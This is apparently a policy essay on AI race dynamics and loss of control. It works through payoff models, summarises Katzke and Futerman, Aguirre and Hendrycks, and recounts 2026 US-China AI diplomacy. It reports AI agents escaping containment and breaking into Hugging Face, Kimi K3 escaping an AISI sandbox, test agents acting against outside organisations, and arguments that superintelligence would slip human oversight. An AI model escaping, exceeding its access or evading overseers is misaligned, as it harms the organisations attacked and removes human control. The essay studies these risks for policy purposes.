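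Most arguments that a weapon would be useless fail once somebody makes it work, but a more capable AI does not refute the claim that people will lose control of very capable AI. People who make this claim, however, have to convince a government both that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and that nobody could command it. A government that accepts only the first point will probably want to build it sooner. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised on an imagined AI crisis. Participants who believed that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

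### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions held by people who want to race to AGI refute the case for racing. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

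One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that, its abilities would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals would have time to match or disrupt gradual progress. It would also have to undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that governments understand all this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

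A race to build superintelligence could start a war. If Chinese leaders expected an American project to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have reason to attack it first, perhaps with a limited strike or a cyberattack on data centres and chip factories. Better security would not remove the danger, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the research would be more tempted to attack. Rivals who had not noticed the importance of superintelligence would leave the project alone, but then there would be no race. Rivals who expected to win might also leave it alone, but in a race that close nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

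Loss of control is another danger. A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so the power that makes it so valuable would also make losing control of it catastrophic. Only a sudden leap in ability would give one country a decisive lead, and such a leap would make loss of control more likely because engineers would have little time to check whether their old methods of control still worked. Competition would shorten that time and draw people and money away from control research.

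Even a race that ended with a controlled superintelligence could damage the winner. The few people in charge of the machine would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign countries. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at Americans who want to race to protect democracy. It would presumably be less persuasive in Beijing, although a Chinese leader might also hesitate to give a few engineers or officers the means to replace him.

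### A trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing make it a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

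They illustrate this with a set of payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. (Their table appears to reverse these last two numbers, but only this order fits their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so verification would not need to be close to perfect. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for policy readers, adds that the more governments fear a race, the weaker the verification they will accept. But the payoffs are illustrative, and a government that valued winning at 20 instead of 2 would race.

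Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese control as bad as no control. It then faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10 per cent.

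Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying such an agreement. States can most easily verify limits on a technology when it looks different from civilian technology and their economies do not yet depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need huge data centres that satellites could see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public, so an inspector would have to decide where ordinary product development stopped and a superintelligence project began.

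The argument also applies to fewer governments than it might seem to. Katzke and Futerman say that most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from racing to superintelligence. These politicians need not believe in a decisive military advantage, and may think only that more capable AI will help the economy and the armed forces. CNAS (2026) gives some support to this more modest view. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might find other means cheaper for some jobs. If that is right, states have less reason to race, but their rivals also have less reason to start a war over AGI.

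### Control Inversion

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre 2025) makes the stronger claim that humans could not control superintelligence on the present path of development, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

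Aguirre separates control from alignment, a looser term for whether a system's goals match what people want. He argues that even a loyal and well-meaning system might be impossible to control, and illustrates this with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of his company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company has 400 hours to act, or ten working weeks. His employees may want to please him, but they can't wait for his answers, so they find ways to manage without him. After a while, he approves decisions he has no time to understand.

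Aguirre's argument about speed and complexity applies even to a perfectly aligned system. He also argues that control is adversarial, because people would be trying to restrain something faster and better at strategy than they are, and their restrictions would eventually fail. His remaining argument is that competition encourages the companies and governments building AI to cut corners, that they gain by delegating more and more decisions to it, and that systems might spread on their own. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick, since even a slightly superhuman system could help to improve itself.

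He concludes that AI will "absorb power" from its owners instead of granting it. The first to build superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all", and being first would determine only who released it.

These arguments support different conclusions. The one about competition supports changing how companies and governments build AI, and would be much weaker if they slowed down together. Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence may be possible in theory, if developers expand its abilities gradually and prove mathematically that each system behaves as specified. He says this would mean reversing almost everything they now do. David Parnas's objection to missile defence software, that a proof is only as good as the specification, would also apply.

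The slow executive in the story would lose power but might still receive excellent profits. Similarly, an aligned superintelligence that ignored its owner's orders could cure diseases and make the country rich. So the claim that an uncontrollable AI gives its owner nothing is too strong for this case. The claim is more convincing about power, which is what a government in an arms race wants, because a president who cannot overrule a machine cannot use it to threaten anyone.

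Timing also weakens the argument. A company or government might gain a great deal from AI for several years before losing control of it, and leaders often care most about those years.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the story of the executive "quite persuasive" and thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted have begun to appear in ordinary AI products. Clark works for Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced models, so he has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to control. Anthropic has continued to build them, and a developer can accept much of Aguirre's case and still do so if it expects its competitors to continue.

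Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for restraint. Its *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) reports that more than 120,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A sceptical official might suspect that Aguirre had already decided in favour of restraint before he made his argument.

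### A worked example

An invented example shows when fear of losing control would be enough to stop a government. Suppose that winning the race and controlling the AI is worth 1 to the winner, and that losing control of it is worth −10 to each state, whoever built it. If both states hold back, each gets 0.3 from the safer AI they can still use.

If *c* is the chance of controlling the machine, a state that races alone can expect *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × (−10), or 11*c* − 10. This is better than 0.3 only if *c* is more than about 94 per cent. Even a government that put the chance at 90 per cent should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

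Now suppose the rival will build the machine anyway, with the same chance *c* of controlling it, and that losing to a rival that controls its machine is worth −1. A state that stays out can expect 9*c* − 10. If it races with an even chance of winning, it can expect 10*c* − 10, because the possible victory and defeat cancel out. Racing is therefore better at any chance of control above zero. Even at a 1 per cent chance, racing is worth −9.90 and staying out −9.91.

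With a 90 per cent chance of control, a state's expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| State races | −0.1 | −1.0 |

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is at least 69 per cent confident that its rival will too. If the chance of controlling the AI is only 50 per cent, 9 per cent confidence is enough, because racing alone is then so dangerous.

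Both governments have to be persuaded. Suppose American officials put the chance that either country could control its AI at 50 per cent, while Chinese officials put it at 99 per cent. China expects a payoff of 0.89 from racing alone, so it will race whatever the United States does. Knowing this, the Americans expect −5 if they race and −5.5 if they don't, so they race even though they fully accept Aguirre's warning. Nixon could give up germ weapons without convincing anyone in Moscow, because the weapons were of little use to the United States whether or not the Soviet Union had them.

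Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their RAND model, somebody is certain to build AGI, and two countries choose only whether to hurry. Hurrying improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country hurries, both face extra risk. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second 2, and that hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. The country then gains a quarter of the difference of 8, or 2. If the expected harm from the extra risk is less than 2, each country hurries whatever the other does. If it is more than 2, both can go slowly, but only if each can check what the other is doing and knows that the other sees the risk in the same way.

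### What changes the answer

The 94 per cent threshold above which racing alone is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad a loss of control would be. If it were a serious but recoverable accident, valued at −1, the threshold would fall to 65 per cent. If it were valued at −100, the threshold would rise to 99.3 per cent. Two governments can therefore agree on the odds and still make opposite choices if one thinks of loss of control as an expensive computer failure and the other thinks of it as extinction.

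Fear of the rival, by contrast, makes a state's restraint depend more on trust. Suppose that defeat by a rival that controls its AI is as bad as losing control, at −10. The threshold for racing alone remains 94 per cent, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. But at a 90 per cent chance of control, the state must now be 93 per cent confident that its rival is holding back, up from 69 per cent, before it will hold back too.

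The example also assumes that joining a race doesn't make it more dangerous, which is doubtful. Suppose a rival working alone and unhurried would have an 80 per cent chance of controlling its AI, but competition would reduce that to 70 per cent for whoever won. Staying out is then worth −2.8 and joining −3. So a state may do better to let its rival go ahead, provided the rival would slow down once it had no competitor.

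The example also assumes that only the winner's machine matters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, starts from the same assumption, but its author says in a comment that the conclusion can change if the loser's machine can also escape. If both states finish their machines, and either machine could cause the same disaster on its own, both have to stay under control. In the worked example, a state should then stay out whenever the chance of control is below 90 per cent, even if it is sure that its rival will race, so here too the argument can work on one government at a time.

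The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work with AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an uncontrollable machine also releases it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. The author answers that two countries may not need the threat of retaliation if each is frightened enough of its own machine. The author also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more. A risk that high would make mutual restraint stable in the worked example, although presidents and generals may give lower estimates than company heads.

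### Whether anyone could control it

Nobody can calculate the chance that people could control a superintelligent AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that such control was possible even in principle. He thinks this should worry anyone who is building superintelligence. He also quotes the objection that calling a friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human ones, some of which are nice. Neither side has a proof, so much depends on who has to provide one. A government that applied Pollack's test for weather modification, under which supporters had to show that a weapon was essential, would wait for evidence of control before building. A government that feared losing a race might demand proof of danger before agreeing not to build.

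Another reply is that control comes in degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses Yampolskiy's account of different kinds of control. At one extreme, a machine obeys every instruction literally, which can be dangerous because people rarely say exactly what they mean. At the other, the machine makes all the decisions and is no longer under human control. Useful systems fall between the two and follow their users' intentions well enough for a particular job.

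*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as a property of the whole arrangement around a machine. The people responsible need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. They do not have to approve every action if they limit what the system may do, monitor it automatically and practise responding to emergencies. On this view, engineers can improve control step by step, but they can also lose it without the machine rebelling. An organisation may keep the right to switch a system off but be unable to do so because essential services depend on it, which is much the same position as that of Aguirre's slow executive.

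Partly controlled systems are also useful already. The Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 got results even though they had to check its work. An official who uses such tools every day may find it hard to believe that better ones will take power away from him. An earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023), argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Systems that lack one of these can still serve as tools. But Aguirre cannot say exactly how much autonomy would turn a tool into something its owner no longer controls, and a government in a race will be tempted to add more.

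The usefulness of today's AI can also support restraint, because states that hold back from a race give up less. In the worked example, if safer AI were worth 0.8 to each state instead of 0.3, a state would gain from racing alone only if it had a 98 per cent chance of control. Medical research and better software are therefore part of the case against a race, as long as an agreement would let countries keep them.

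The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI's test agents acted against outside people and organisations, which showed that their developers had not fully controlled them. But AISI found out what the agents had done, and nobody was harmed. The agents were also much less capable than superintelligence would be, so their failures may be poor evidence of what a stronger system would do or how well people could monitor it. In a 2026 statement reprinted in Import AI, signatories including chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned of a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced research.

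Progress on control could make restraint harder. In the worked example, two states that trust each other hold back when the chance of control is 90 per cent, and each gets a payoff of 0.3. If research raises the chance to 95 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with −0.5. The exact figures are only illustrative, but states are probably most tempted to build a machine they can almost control.

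This matters for proposals to delay superintelligence while people learn to control it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Fear of losing control might be enough to start such a slowdown. But as research on control succeeded, that fear would fade, and the agreement would depend more and more on verification.

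### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to hold back for another reason: their rivals would wreck the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat alone may be enough to deter the state.

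The threat of sabotage could restrain even a government that is confident it can control superintelligence. In the worked example, a government with a 97 per cent chance of control expects a gain of 0.67 from racing if no rival interferes, so Aguirre's warning would not stop it. If it also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will destroy the project and leave it with nothing, its expected gain falls to about 0.27, slightly less than it would get from mutual restraint.

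Katzke and Futerman see attacks on AI projects as a likely cause of war, though they make almost the same prediction about rivals as Hendrycks and his co-authors, who hope that the threat of attack will keep the peace. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), a reply to critics, says that stabilising measures are needed to turn the urge to sabotage into deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, points out that great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars.

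Sabotage would also be harder to manage than nuclear retaliation. A missile launch is unmistakable, but rivals would have to judge from the outside when an AI project had become dangerous. If they waited too long, the threat would fail, and if they acted too soon, they might attack an ordinary commercial data centre. The threat would also give every country a reason to hide and protect its projects, making an agreement harder to verify.

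### Keeping options open

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. It advises against trying to win the race or restricting progress. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* similarly looks for "no-regret" steps that would make sense under several strategies.

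This advice suits a government that doesn't know whom to believe about control. It could also make restraint a little easier, because a country that can survive coming second has less to fear from a rival that cheats. If better defences reduced the harm from losing in the worked example from 1 to 0.2, a state with a 90 per cent chance of control would need to be 57 per cent confident in its rival instead of 69 per cent. The change is modest because the state would still be giving up a chance of winning.

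Keeping options open also has a drawback. Estonia's ministers gave freedom of choice as a reason for leaving the mine ban, although their army did not want the mines. A government that keeps the option of racing to superintelligence may not intend to use it, but its rival can see only the data centres, the researchers and the refusal to rule anything out.

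## What the United States and China said and did in 2026

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington, after weeks of warnings from American researchers that it might escape human control. Neither leader wanted to slow AI down. Trump disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and had told the United Nations that week that American government documents would call it "super intelligence", or SI. An American official who talks about superintelligence may therefore mean any kind of AI.

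In June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. In RAND's crisis exercises, participants with similar beliefs wanted a more aggressive response.

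### The September summit

On 24 September, the main day of the talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". "That is China's position also," he added, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) later recalled that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was making a judgement about strategic value, that the United States might lose its lead if it accepted limits.

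He was partly right about China. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry for a slower pace. But Xi asked for safeguards and urged at the White House that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical except for the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change, according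 to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The dialogue had started a few days earlier, during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The trade talks may have been the easiest place to begin, because trade officials from the two countries were already meeting regularly. Starting there also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so either government could use one issue as leverage on the other.

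Neither the United States nor China has explained which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two possible examples occurred that summer. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a closed environment where Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. If an escaped agent damaged a foreign power network, the victim might take the damage for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent that dangerous mistake.

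Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But a warning channel does not stop either country from building or using anything, and a government could support one while developing AI as fast as it can.

At the summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders.

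Within a week, Trump said the United States would not slow AI development. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

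On 20 November, after returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment in three ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

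These would be very different promises. The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the last would cover only the decision to start something large and might allow machines to make every decision after that. None of them defines "involved", a word that fits both a general who spends an hour questioning a plan and an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds.

The Chinese record does not mention military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two men agreed. It lists one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The longer Chinese-language report,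 *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence.

Xi had also made almost the same remark before, at an AI conference in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September.

The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Official summaries of such meetings are short, and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons. Bessent may have been giving the American interpretation of a general remark, or describing a conversation that China did not want to publish. But an unpublished promise is easy to abandon, because China can later deny making it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

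President Joe Biden got a firmer statement from Xi in November 2024. After they met in Peru, both governments announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also brief and included no way to check compliance, but it covered one clearly defined decision, and both governments put it in writing. If Bessent's account is right, the 2026 promise covers far more weapons, but it is much vaguer and only one side has described it.

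### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials were writing about losing control of AI before Xi began raising it with Trump. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to the framework, future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence might come first. This is close to the argument American writers had been making that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

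In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

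For now, it seems more likely that the essay marks no change in policy. Its main idea had been in official documents for two years, while Chinese companies kept releasing powerful models that anyone could download. The essay is still useful evidence of what party officials may safely write, and it suggests that an American who raised the danger in Beijing would not have to explain it from scratch.

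He might still have trouble convincing anyone there that China should slow down. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. The newspaper had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had some of the best models and a pause would keep it ahead. Kissinger had reacted similarly to the Soviet idea of banning MIRVs.

China has gone further with rules for its own companies. In May 2026 its regulators issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with threats such as tampering with the data an agent learns from.

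These rules are a form of restraint, and a utility argument would support them, because buyers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. But they govern how companies build agents without limiting how capable those agents may become. A government can promise that AI will always stay under human control and keep building more powerful systems, as long as it assumes they will obey. The promise would limit what the government builds only if it accepted that some systems can't be controlled and agreed not to build them.

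### Chips and cyberattacks

The two governments' actions in 2026 suggest that they expect AI to be very valuable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and he thought the companies were many years behind.

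The chip restrictions limit only a rival's AI. They rest on the premise that AI is worth having, the opposite of a utility argument, because a government would have no reason to keep a useless technology from its rival.

Each government also describes the other's models as a danger to its computer networks. The Straits Times reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned on 13 September that American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, might endanger the computer systems China most depends on. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Both men concluded that their own country should become stronger. Chen called for a comprehensive improvement in AI security, and Bessent said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead.

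Bessent also insisted that the commitment on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He probably meant to reassure people that rivalry would not undermine the agreement. His statement also implies that the United States would not lose any of its advantage over China by keeping a human involved.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government fought one of its own suppliers over a similar condition, which is surprising if keeping humans in charge is such a small concession. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

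Anthropic went to court to challenge both the Pentagon's designation and a parallel one made under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

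One explanation is that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, or at least the freedom to have them. Estonia's ministers had similarly left the mine treaty to give their army more choice, although they did not plan to use mines.

Another is that the Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting the rules. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army that depends on a model would not want its supplier to be able to change how the model behaves during a war. On this view, the Pentagon was also defending human control of AI, but it wanted its own commanders to have that control.

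The two explanations could both be true, and the public record does not show which mattered more. Either way, the dispute is evidence against the idea that the United States has decided autonomous weapons are not worth having. A government that had decided this could have accepted Anthropic's condition on weapons and argued only about surveillance.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that contains the ban on blinding lasers. They agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but have not concluded a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked them to conclude a binding one by 2026.

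The convention works by consensus, so any country that values these weapons can block a ban. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Canada did with mines, but the countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

China's public position is cautious. In September 2026 Sun Lei, its deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to be careful with military AI so as to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. This is a utility argument, because he was warning of outcomes that would leave everyone worse off, but it depends on other countries holding back too.

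The promise Bessent described would settle little in Geneva even if China confirmed it, because diplomats there are mainly concerned with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. A rule about who launches a major operation could leave all of those weapons legal.

### What it costs to keep a human in command

No official on either side has publicly defended the Shenzhen commitment by saying that autonomous military decisions are of little use. Bessent presented it as a matter of responsibility, and Xi spoke about safety. But the commitment would be easy to accept on grounds of usefulness, because commanders already want to control their own forces. A machine that could start a war without human approval would take away a decision that presidents and generals want to make themselves. The Chinese Communist Party would also have reason to object because it insists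 on its authority over the army.

Military policy reflected this preference well before 2026. In 2012 the Pentagon directed that autonomous weapons should let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2022, two years before Biden and Xi made their statement, the United States made it official policy to keep a human involved in every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

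Even governments that had a strong reason to automate have hesitated. In the 1980s Soviet planners considered a system that would order nuclear retaliation by itself if an American attack killed the country's leaders, but according to the historian David Hoffman, they chose to leave the final decision to a few officers in a protected bunker. A fully automatic system would have made retaliation more certain, but it could also have started a nuclear war by mistake.

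Keeping a human involved is a greater disadvantage in small, fast engagements. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed must either choose its own target or abort its attack. Armies value autonomy most in such cases, and Bessent's narrower versions of the promise exclude them by referring only to "major" actions. Similarly, American officials supported the version of the 1970s weather treaty that mostly covered techniques their forces did not have.

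Cyberattacks are harder to classify. An automated attack that shut down a country's electricity would surely be a major action, but one that quietly spread through its networks for months might not be, even if it made such a shutdown possible. Neither government has said which cyberattacks it would count as major actions.

A promise that is easy to make can still be useful. If commanders prefer to make these decisions themselves, neither country has much reason to cheat, so it matters less that neither can check on the other. The promise might also strengthen the position of an officer who objects to handing a decision to a machine.

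Requiring human approval could become a greater military disadvantage. Suppose AI became so much faster than human staff officers that waiting for a person's approval usually meant losing. Commanders would have a reason to give up some control, and each side would worry that the other already had. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lost support in this way once aircraft improved.

So far neither government has given up an AI capability it wanted. The limits they have accepted mostly require AI to obey its users, who would want that anyway. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there.
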